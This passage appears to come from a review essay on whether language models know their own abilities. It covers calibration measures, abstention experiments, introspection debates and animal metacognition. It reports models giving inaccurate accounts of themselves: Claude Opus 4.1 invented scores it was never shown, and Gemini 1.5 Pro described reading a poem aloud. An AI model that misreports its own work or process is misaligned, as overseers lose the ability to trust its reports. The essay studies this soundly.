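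So the models had no overall advantage when reading about themselves. Self-knowledge might still have helped slightly in some cases, since the results vary a lot and a quarter of all pairings made performance worse. The skills are also hard to judge by reading them. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two skills would help more, it was right 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

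Other experiments do find an advantage for self-written skills. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 passed 69.8% of tasks with its own skills and 65.0% with skills from Claude Opus 4.6. In *ASDA* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.0 points from skills based on its own failures and lost 2.3 points with skills based on the failures of the older Haiku 3.5. But the skills in these comparisons also came from different experience. Haiku 3.5's failures may be a poor guide to Haiku 4.5's, regardless of who writes the skills. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the record the same and changing only who wrote skills from it.

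In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), skills written by people raised the pass rates of three agents by 18.2 to 24.8 points on 87 tasks, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the agents had to write their skills after reading the task but without solving it, so they had no solution of their own to learn from. Li and colleagues also examined 12 runs from two of the agents and found that in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills it had written.

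*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign that a skill written by a model can contain information about that model. A small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, wrote a skill for spreadsheet tasks that raised its own score from 14.6% to 21.1%. The same skill cut the score of Google's stronger Gemini-3.5-Flash from 50.5% to 18.1%. Tang and colleagues found that the skill contained many workarounds, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, which spared the small model some errors but stopped Gemini from writing complete programs. These workarounds reflect Qwen-3.5-4B's weaknesses, but the model could have learned about those weaknesses from the record of its failed attempts. Qwen-3.5-4B scored higher still, at 33.0%, with a skill that the larger Qwen-3.6-27B had written from its own experience.

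## The case that models monitor what they know

A model can write notes on its failures by reading a record of them, but it has no such record when it is about to answer a new question. Several groups of researchers argue that language models have an internal signal of their own certainty, and that they can act on it by declining a question or passing it to someone else. These researchers could be right even if skill labels describe only problems.

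### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model attempts four tasks. Its confidence is 0.9 and 0.7 on the two it solves, and 0.8 and 0.6 on the two it fails. Its average confidence is 0.75, but it succeeds only half the time, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't closely match its success rate. With more tasks, researchers usually group the tasks by confidence, compare confidence with the success rate in each group, and average the gaps.

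Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The example has four success-failure pairs. The success at 0.9 ranks above both failures, while the one at 0.7 ranks above the failure at 0.6 but not the one at 0.8. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

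Discrimination matters more than calibration for self-monitoring. A model that gave 50% for every question and got half of them right would be perfectly calibrated, yet it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a participant who is 100% confident of every right answer and 99% confident of every wrong one has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. An outsider can also correct overconfidence without knowing which answers are right. Subtracting 25 percentage points from each forecast in the earlier example lowers the average to 50% but leaves AUROC at 0.75.

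AUROC has its own flaw, which is that it depends partly on how good the model is at the task. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, which treats a choice between two answers as a judgement based on noisy evidence. Take the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The evidence for "positive" tends to be stronger when the sentence really is positive, but the two ranges overlap. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

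d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that answers "positive" for 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Two models can have very different AUROCs even if both use their evidence perfectly when they rate their confidence. For example, one might have a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. If neither favors one answer, and the evidence follows equally wide bell curves, the first model gets 69% right and has an AUROC of 0.66, while the second gets 84% right and has an AUROC of 0.80.

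Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the available evidence went into the ratings. Both imaginary models score 1. A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 would score 0.7, meaning its ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind its answers. The ratio can also exceed 1, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that the confidence draws on information beyond what produced the answer.

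Servajean and Servajean measured these ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Every ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the models' confidence was informative but not as informative as it could have been. GPT-5 was much better at detecting the deleted "the", with a d′ more than twice that of either other model. Its ratio was also higher, but the researchers couldn't establish that the difference was large enough to matter, so its confidence may have been no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

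The ratio works only for tasks with two possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) originally reported it for open-ended factual questions, where it comes out near 1 regardless of what the model does. A revised version in July 2026 replaced those results with a different measure. Servajean and Servajean warn that, even for two-answer tasks, recent work has challenged the assumption that the ratio is fully independent of skill and of a general tendency to be confident.

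### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the largest model gave to the options were close to the actual rates of success. This calibration depended on having concrete options to compare. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse.

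They then had the model judge its own answers. After answering a question, the model was shown the question and its answer and classified the answer as true or false. P(True) is the probability it assigned to "true". Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Calibration was poor unless the prompt contained examples of the task. On short questions, the judgements improved when the model was also shown several of its other attempts.

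Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a judgement about the world, whether a particular answer is correct, and point out that the model had no way to tell its own answers from anyone else's. P(True) therefore isn't necessarily self-knowledge. To get closer to self-knowledge, they introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. This is a form of in-advance confidence because the model estimates it from the question alone.

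To train the model to produce P(IK), the researchers collected 30 of its answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. They then added a new output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict the share of correct answers. The table gives AUROC for the 52-billion-weight model, first after training on trivia only and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming.

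| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability carried over to new tasks, but unevenly. GSM8K is the fairest test of the model in the last column because it was in neither training set, and the model scored well above guessing there but far from perfectly. The high score for arithmetic may be less impressive than it looks, since sums with longer numbers are obviously harder.

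P(IK) also depended on what else was in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The training had used only questions without added text, yet P(IK) reflected more than how obscure a question was. But a person reading the prompt could also see that the article contained the answer, so the rise doesn't require access to hidden states.

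To test whether P(IK) simply measures how hard a question is for everyone, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, which had the same size and design but were trained on different text. On trivia questions that only one model got right, each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher for the questions it alone knew than for those only the other knew. This is weak evidence that P(IK) reflects something specific to the model. They also trained each model to predict the other's success. B's success was predicted better by training B than by training A (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85), but A's success was predicted equally well by either.

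### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) examines what models do rather than what they say about themselves, because models learned to talk about thinking from people's writing. Psychologists have long had to study animals this way. Some experiments let an animal skip trials and check whether it skips the ones it would probably get wrong. Others test whether an animal can prepare for its own future needs, for instance by storing food.

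In the Delegate Game, a model works with an imaginary teammate to answer as many questions correctly as possible. The model first takes an ordinary test, which shows what it knows. Later, it gets a prompt containing 50 other questions, its own answers to them, and whether the teammate got each one right. It then sees the questions from the first test again and can either answer each one or delegate it to the teammate. A model that can tell what it knows should delegate the questions it got wrong on the test and answer the ones it got right.

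Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3. The questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts. Each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

A model could play this game well by delegating any question that looks hard. Ackerman's analysis therefore controlled for each question's subject, its length, how much of it consisted of numbers and symbols, and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. Where a model's probabilities were available, the analysis also controlled for the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. If the model delegated only because a question looked hard for people, this estimate should explain its choices.

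Many models still tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong. The effect was small. The highest partial correlation (the correlation that remains after accounting for the controls) was 0.3, which explains only about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions, though newer models generally did better.

This first measure may be too strict, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman also measured how widely a model had spread its probability across the options on the earlier test, which could range from 97% on one option to an even split among four. Delegation tracked this uncertainty more closely, with partial correlations of nearly 0.5 for the best model. So some models did act on their uncertainty, but it did not reliably predict their mistakes.

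"Delegate" competes with the answers to be the model's next word, so a simpler explanation for this result is that the model picks "delegate" when no answer stands out, without judging what it knows. To test this, Ackerman had some of the more successful models decide whether to answer or delegate before giving any answer, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained, so competition between the options may be part of the explanation but is probably not all of it.

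The models also relied heavily on surface features of the questions, often more than on their own uncertainty, and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from them. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. When models were asked directly for their confidence, their answers depended more on surface features than their delegation decisions did, and in most cases were less closely tied to their uncertainty.

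Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices without being asked, and its explanations support Ackerman's distrust of self-reports. The prompt didn't include the model's score on the first 50 questions, but the model made up scores, including 22%, 36% and 64%.

A model that used self-knowledge well would help its team score higher than either member could alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams scored substantially lower than their better member would have by answering every question.

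### The Second Chance Game

A model might know that it can answer a question without knowing what it will say, just as a person can be sure that they know a word without being able to recall it. Ackerman's other game tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman shows the model a question from the earlier test with its previous answer hidden, tells it, sometimes falsely, that this answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid it.

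Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a second version, telling the models only that their earlier response was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have.

The models might have done this without anticipating their answers, by picking at random, choosing something implausible or behaving more erratically, so Ackerman checked for each. A model that picks at random should do no better than chance on the questions it originally got wrong. If a model anticipates its answer, it should often switch to its second choice, and needn't become less certain overall. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. These three weren't the best at the Delegate Game, which suggests that anticipating an answer and judging confidence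 are separate abilities.

Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain, which fits poorly with the idea that they work out their old answer and avoid it. The answer a model is surest of should be the easiest for it to predict, and therefore to avoid. Perhaps being told that it was wrong just makes a model's top answer a little less probable, which is enough to change its response only when another answer was nearly as probable.

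Ackerman concludes that models have some metacognition, but that it is weak, depends on context and seems to work differently from people's. The games have no human results for comparison. Ackerman can't rule out that a few clues to difficulty remained despite the controls, or that some models had learned in training which subjects they are bad at.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* gives newer models a similar choice. After each answer, the model keeps or withdraws it, and its score is the share of wrong answers it withdraws minus the share of right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, averaging 39 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about zero because it kept nearly every answer. DeepSeek R1 got every question right on four of the tests and then withdrew more than 90% of its answers. Among the other 19 models, the ranking by this score was roughly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

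That reversal is a good reason to measure monitoring separately from accuracy, but the ranking is unreliable because accurate models make few mistakes, which leaves little data for judging their monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6's best result, 93 points, comes from an 88-question test on which it made only two mistakes, and that test supplies nearly half of its average.

### Changing a model's confidence

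In all of these experiments, researchers observe a correlation between models' confidence and their behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also changed the models' confidence. Their study, mostly the work of Google DeepMind, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

One experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, each with four options. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence. The model then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and more often when its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording,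 or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

Abstaining on more than half the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% on the full set to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. The model clearly acted on its confidence, but its choices only loosely separated the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

This part of the study still shows only a correlation. An unfamiliar name in a question might lower a model's confidence and separately make it abstain, because people often write "I don't know" in reply to such questions. Statistical controls account only for the clues that researchers think to measure. If researchers instead change the model's internal state and keep the question the same, the question's wording can't explain any change in behaviour.

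Kumaran and colleagues manipulated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took the model's hidden states from 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and from 25 on which its preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the weak group's average from the strong group's, which gave them a list of numbers they could add to the hidden states to strengthen confidence or subtract to suppress it. On 500 other questions, the model normally abstained about 28% of the time. It abstained on 66.5% when they strongly suppressed its confidence and on 7.0% when they strongly boosted it.

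The size of this effect shows that something in the hidden states controls abstention, but that something may not be confidence. The researchers picked their 50 questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so they may have found and adjusted only that preference. They also calculate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining. Since Gemma abstains whenever that option is the most probable, the measure nearly contains the result it is supposed to explain.

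Another part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers showed each model its original answer and asked it to rate its confidence from "no chance" to "almost certain". Abstaining wasn't an option at that point, so competition between answering and abstaining can't have produced the ratings. In all four models they analyzed, the ratings helped predict which questions the model would later abstain on, even after allowing for difficulty and for the probability of its chosen answer. Kumaran and colleagues see this as consistent with second-order computation, in which a model represents its own states, but accept that the result doesn't prove it.

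The models could also follow instructions about when to abstain, but not accurately. When told to answer only if their confidence was above a certain threshold, they abstained more as the threshold rose. But GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

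A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), compared how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is right and whether it will commit to that answer. Models answered questions and rated their confidence before they were told they could abstain. They then decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In the models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC typically 0.13 to 0.20 higher. When the probability of the chosen option was used as the predictor instead, the difference was typically only 0.02. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models.

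Kumaran also ran a more convincing version of the intervention, using a direction taken from hidden states that were linked to stated confidence and recorded before any mention of abstaining. Adding this direction to Gemma 4's hidden states still changed how often the model abstained. This makes it more likely that models have an internal state that affects both their stated confidence and their behavior. But that state is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. After Kumaran removed what stated confidence had in common with the option probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was correct.

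## The case that these reports are not self-knowledge

Language models learn from text in which people describe maths problems, name the methods that solve them and complain about the hard ones. Sceptics argue that a model could have learned to give skill labels and forecasts from this text, without any access to its own workings, so even accurate ones aren't, on their own, evidence of self-knowledge. Psychologists have made much the same argument about people since the 1970s.

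### How people explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

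People also misreport how they solve problems. In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said something like it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

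Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by judging what cause is plausible, not by remembering what happened in their heads. Their best evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a long job application and rated the applicant. The application varied between readers in details such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each detail had influenced their ratings. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would influence someone. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

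| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The result for intelligence matters most for language models, because here the readers' reports were accurate. The observers' guesses were accurate too, with a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. People commonly take good grades as a sign of intelligence, so the readers could have given accurate reports without any access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson expect this kind of accuracy wherever a culture has clear rules about which responses should follow from which facts.

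School maths is an extreme case because textbooks state which methods go with which problems. If GPT-4 solves a problem by the textbook method, the textbook label will be true of its reasoning whether or not it can observe that reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. They also suggest asking a stockbroker how a neighbouring stockbroker weighs the same information, to check whether the self-report adds anything. A similar control for skill labels would be to ask GPT-4 which skill another solver would use.

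These experiments don't show that people never have access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but they knew of no research programme continuing its experiments.

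### Animals that decline hard questions

Doubts about self-reports don't apply to Ackerman's Delegate Game, which relies on models' choices. Its closest precedent is a dispute over an experiment with a dolphin called Natua. Smith and other colleagues published the experiment in 1995, and Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) look back on it in *Animal Metacognition*. Natua had to make one response to a tone of 2,100 Hz and another to any lower tone. A third response let him skip the trial and get an easy one. He skipped most often at around 2,085 Hz, where he could hardly tell the tones apart. He also hesitated and wavered as he swam on such trials, so he seemed to know that he was unsure.

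Smith and colleagues themselves raise a simpler explanation, that Natua may just have learned to avoid tones near 2,085 Hz. Answering them had mostly led to timeouts, while skipping them brought an easier trial. A language model could similarly have learned to delegate certain kinds of question without registering any uncertainty.

Later experiments with monkeys made this explanation less convincing. Robert Hampton showed macaques a picture and, after a delay, let them take or decline a memory test on it. He reused the same pictures, so no particular picture signalled a hard trial. On some trials he showed no picture, and the monkeys declined far more of those tests, even though the delay was the same. They must have been responding to something internal, such as the strength of a memory. In another experiment, monkeys got their rewards and penalties only at the end of a block of trials,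 and in a different order from the trials, so they couldn't link an outcome to a particular image. One of the two monkeys still declined trials sensibly.

In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that monkeys make flexible decisions in these tasks but deny that the decisions are metacognitive. A monkey facing a hard choice may expect that neither answer will earn a reward, and so prefer to skip. This is a judgement about the risk of an outcome, not about the monkey's own mind. Carruthers and Williams argue that a metacognitive process must be *about* another process, and that controlling one isn't enough. Attention controls perception, for instance, but isn't considered metacognitive. Similarly, a hesitant judgement that the left line is longer is still about the line, whereas the thought "I am uncertain whether the left line is longer" is about the thinker's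 own judgement.

Capuchin monkeys provide some support for this account. They made little sensible use of the skip option when choosing between two answers, where a guess would succeed half the time. When researchers gave them six answers, which cut the odds of a lucky guess to below 20%, the monkeys began to skip the hard trials. This fits an earlier suggestion by Carruthers and Ritchie that capuchins may just be less sensitive to risk. But the monkeys may also have known they were unsure in both tests and seen no reason to skip when a guess had even odds.

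In a more informative study of people, Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams, gave adults a skipping task modelled on the one used with monkeys and another task in which they stated their confidence. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as other adults at skipping but worse at stating their confidence. Carruthers and Williams conclude that stating confidence, unlike skipping, relies on the abilities we use to work out what other people are thinking. They accept that there could instead be two separate kinds of metacognition.

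The evidence from language models is mixed. Ackerman found that models' stated confidence depended more on surface features than their decisions to delegate did, which resembles the split in people. But in Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence predicted quite well whether a model would stand by its answer, so stated confidence and behavior can't be entirely separate.

Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, object that the mathematical models critics use to explain animals' choices by conditioning would also fit the choices of a person who consciously knew they were unsure. That is a good reason not to treat the fit as evidence against metacognition, but it also means that a pattern of choices alone can't establish it.

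Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their thinking. But they still find it hard to distinguish being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain, and they see brain research as one way to do so. A monkey with part of its prefrontal cortex impaired can remember something yet act as if it didn't, which suggests that memory and judgements about memory rely on different mechanisms.

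Researchers can look inside a language model much more easily than inside a monkey's brain, but Carruthers and Williams's objection still applies to the findings so far. The hidden states that Kumaran and colleagues changed in Gemma clearly affect whether the model abstains, but they could do that without representing the model's uncertainty.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection, meaning a model's ability to inspect its own hidden states. One is privileged access, which requires a model's report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The triangle label fails this condition unless it contains something that a reader of the question couldn't have supplied.

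The other condition is second-order computation. The report must come from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues add this condition because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, including tasks that nobody would call introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

A model could even have privileged access without second-order computation. Suppose someone asks a model for the third letter of the answer it would give to a question. The model might work out the answer without writing it down, then give its third letter. Someone who had only the question might not predict that letter, but the model would be processing the answer rather than its own computation. A model could do well at Ackerman's Second Chance Game in the same way, by working out its old answer again and choosing a different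 one.

Singh and colleagues explain second-order computation by comparing ordinary programs with reflective ones. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, as a till does when it adds up prices. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, for example that it is storing a number under the name "total", and act on that description. Language models use their hidden states, but it is disputed whether they also represent those states.

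A report's accuracy can't settle whether it is self-knowledge. Suppose a researcher tampers with a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and makes them unusually large. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever their size passed a threshold. The sentence would usually be true, and the tampering would have caused it, but the rule only reacts to size, much as a smoke alarm reacts to particles in the air. Reports of confidence could work the same way, if an even spread of probability across the possible answers directly made the words "I'm not sure" more likely.

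Singh and colleagues suggest ways to test whether a model is doing more than applying a threshold rule. If a hidden state represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should also use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Researchers could also make the numbers large without tampering, or tamper without making them large, and check whether the report depends on the size of the numbers or on the tampering.

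They don't claim that passing these tests would prove second-order computation, and they offer no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. No experiment can yet establish that a model meets this condition, so the lack of one gives sceptics little evidence that models don't meet it. Singh and colleagues' own experiments, on whether models can report their hidden states, don't test the condition directly either. They conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient.

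### Can a model tell its own temperature?

A dispute over a model's report of its own sampling temperature shows how much these conditions matter. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's text is. The model gives each possible next word a score s, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is sixteen times as likely at 0.5 but only twice as likely at 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text. The user or a program sets the temperature, and the model doesn't receive the number as part of its input.

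Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model's report about itself counts if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They apply the definition to two reports from Google's Gemini models.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included jotting down words and reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have read anything aloud, and it wasn't one of the models that reason at length before they answer. Comșa and Shanahan reject the description as self-knowledge and conclude that the model was most likely imitating the way people describe their writing.

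People have no sampling temperature, so a model can't report its own by imitating human introspection. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and it sometimes interpreted the question as being about body temperature. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love, and answered "HIGH".

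Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection. The temperature influenced the sentence, and the model reasoned from the sentence to the right answer. They chose the examples to clarify a concept, not to measure accuracy, and they say the model wasn't always right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, he can accurately report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report. But he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would require introspection to use a process that gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation.

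Their first study tested whether the reports follow the temperature or just the style of the text. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, each wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature from it. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The researchers tried every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the real temperature, all four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs than about elephants.

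In the second study, the models judged sentences that they or other models had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than about those of other models. Song and colleagues conclude that the models rely on general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like.

This second result is weaker than it sounds, because none of the judgements beat guessing. The models judged themselves and others equally badly, so there was no accurate self-report for an outsider to match. Such reports would also fail Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires accuracy. The low scores are partly due to the design. Two-thirds of the prompts asked for a factual or crazy sentence, and a model that judges only by style will get about half of those right. A fairer test of privileged access would use longer passages with no instructions about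 style, so that the effect of temperature could be seen.

A model could have a small advantage over another model in such a test. The temperature takes effect only after the model has scored the possible words, so it affects only the text. But a model that rereads its own sentence could notice words it would have scored as unlikely, while another model would have to estimate those scores from its own. Nothing in Song and colleagues' results suggests that models do this.

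The first study weakens Comșa and Shanahan's example more, because it shows how easily an instruction about style can outweigh the effect of the temperature. They could reply that their definition does not require reports to be reliable under all conditions, and that Song and colleagues tested different models. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini 1.0 Pro because its text varied more with temperature than Gemini 1.5 Pro's did.

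### Self-knowledge without an inner scanner

The dispute about temperature rests on a disagreement over what self-knowledge is. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on how people introspect, but their definition fits one family of accounts, on which we learn about our own minds much as we learn about other people's, for example by interpreting what we do and say. They open their paper with E. M. Forster's question, "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" On these accounts, a model that infers its temperature from its own sentence is learning about itself in the same way people do.

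On another view, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Alex Byrne, we often answer questions about our minds by looking at the world. To decide whether you believe it will rain, you think about the weather. If Byrne is right, the case for Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) is stronger, because judging whether an answer is correct may be a normal way to find out whether you believe it.

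Comșa and Shanahan require neither privileged access nor second-order computation. Song and colleagues require privileged access, as do Nisbett and Wilson when they ask for reports to be more accurate than an observer's guesses. Carruthers and Williams require second-order representation but not privileged access, because they think human metacognition is mind-reading directed at oneself. Only Singh and colleagues require both.

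The strictest standard might exclude a lot of human metacognition. Someone who thinks "I must be nervous, because I keep checking the clock" has a thought about their own state, but anyone watching could have reached the same conclusion. Subias and colleagues point out that people may rely on outside cues when they judge their own knowledge, so they find it questionable to rule out metacognition in an animal just because it does the same. In 2009, Smith and colleagues had similarly criticized those who count every internal state as a stimulus, because by that standard even conscious human metacognition would be mere conditioning.

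Second-order computation is the more disputed of the two conditions. Proust (2019) suggests that the prefix "meta" leads people to assume that metacognition must involve representations of representations. Some researchers instead recognise a procedural kind, in which an animal follows a simple rule, such as looking for more information when it can't easily remember something. The animal needn't represent the rule or its own ignorance. But according to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, even this kind is usually thought to need private cues, so dropping second-order computation would still leave a need for something like privileged access.

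Singh and colleagues reply that self-knowledge by inference is easier to achieve and isn't what makes claims about introspective machines exciting. They dispute the idea that models have a special capacity to inspect their hidden states. This is fair, but it narrows their conclusion. A student who learns from her marks that she forgets dates has metacognitive knowledge by Schraw and Moshman's definition, and Singh and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out a model learning about itself in the same way.

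Song and colleagues also require privileged access for a practical reason, which doesn't depend on how people know their own minds. They want to know whether asking a model about itself could replace outside checks on its honesty and reliability. If a second model can read the same text and judge it equally well with the same amount of computation, asking the first model about itself has no advantage.

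## Do skill labels describe the problem or the model that labels it?

Didolkar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a mathematical skill "that would be required to solve the question", not for one that it would use itself. GPT-4 could therefore label the questions without considering itself. Yet the researchers treat the labels as evidence about GPT-4's own reasoning.

### The missing premise

They argue that GPT-4's labels reflect how it reasons, because the labels are sensible and GPT-4 does better when shown solved problems with a matching label.

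Good evidence suggests that models write sensible labels, and not only in maths. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model name the core skills behind tasks in law, finance, healthcare and other fields. On a sample of 50 tasks, two people who didn't know where the labels came from accepted an average of 92.6% of the labels. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the skills GPT-4o listed for a question were usually relevant even when GPT-4o got the question wrong.

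The conclusion also depends on the examples helping because the labels match how GPT-4 in particular works. The examples may instead help only because problems with the same label have similar solutions, which would be useful to anyone solving them. In that case, the labels would be sensible and useful because they describe the problems well, and their usefulness wouldn't be evidence about how GPT-4 works.

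### GPT-4's labels help other models

Didolkar and colleagues also gave GPT-4's labels to Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model, and had GPT-4 solve problems with labels from GPT-3.5. The table shows their results on MATH.

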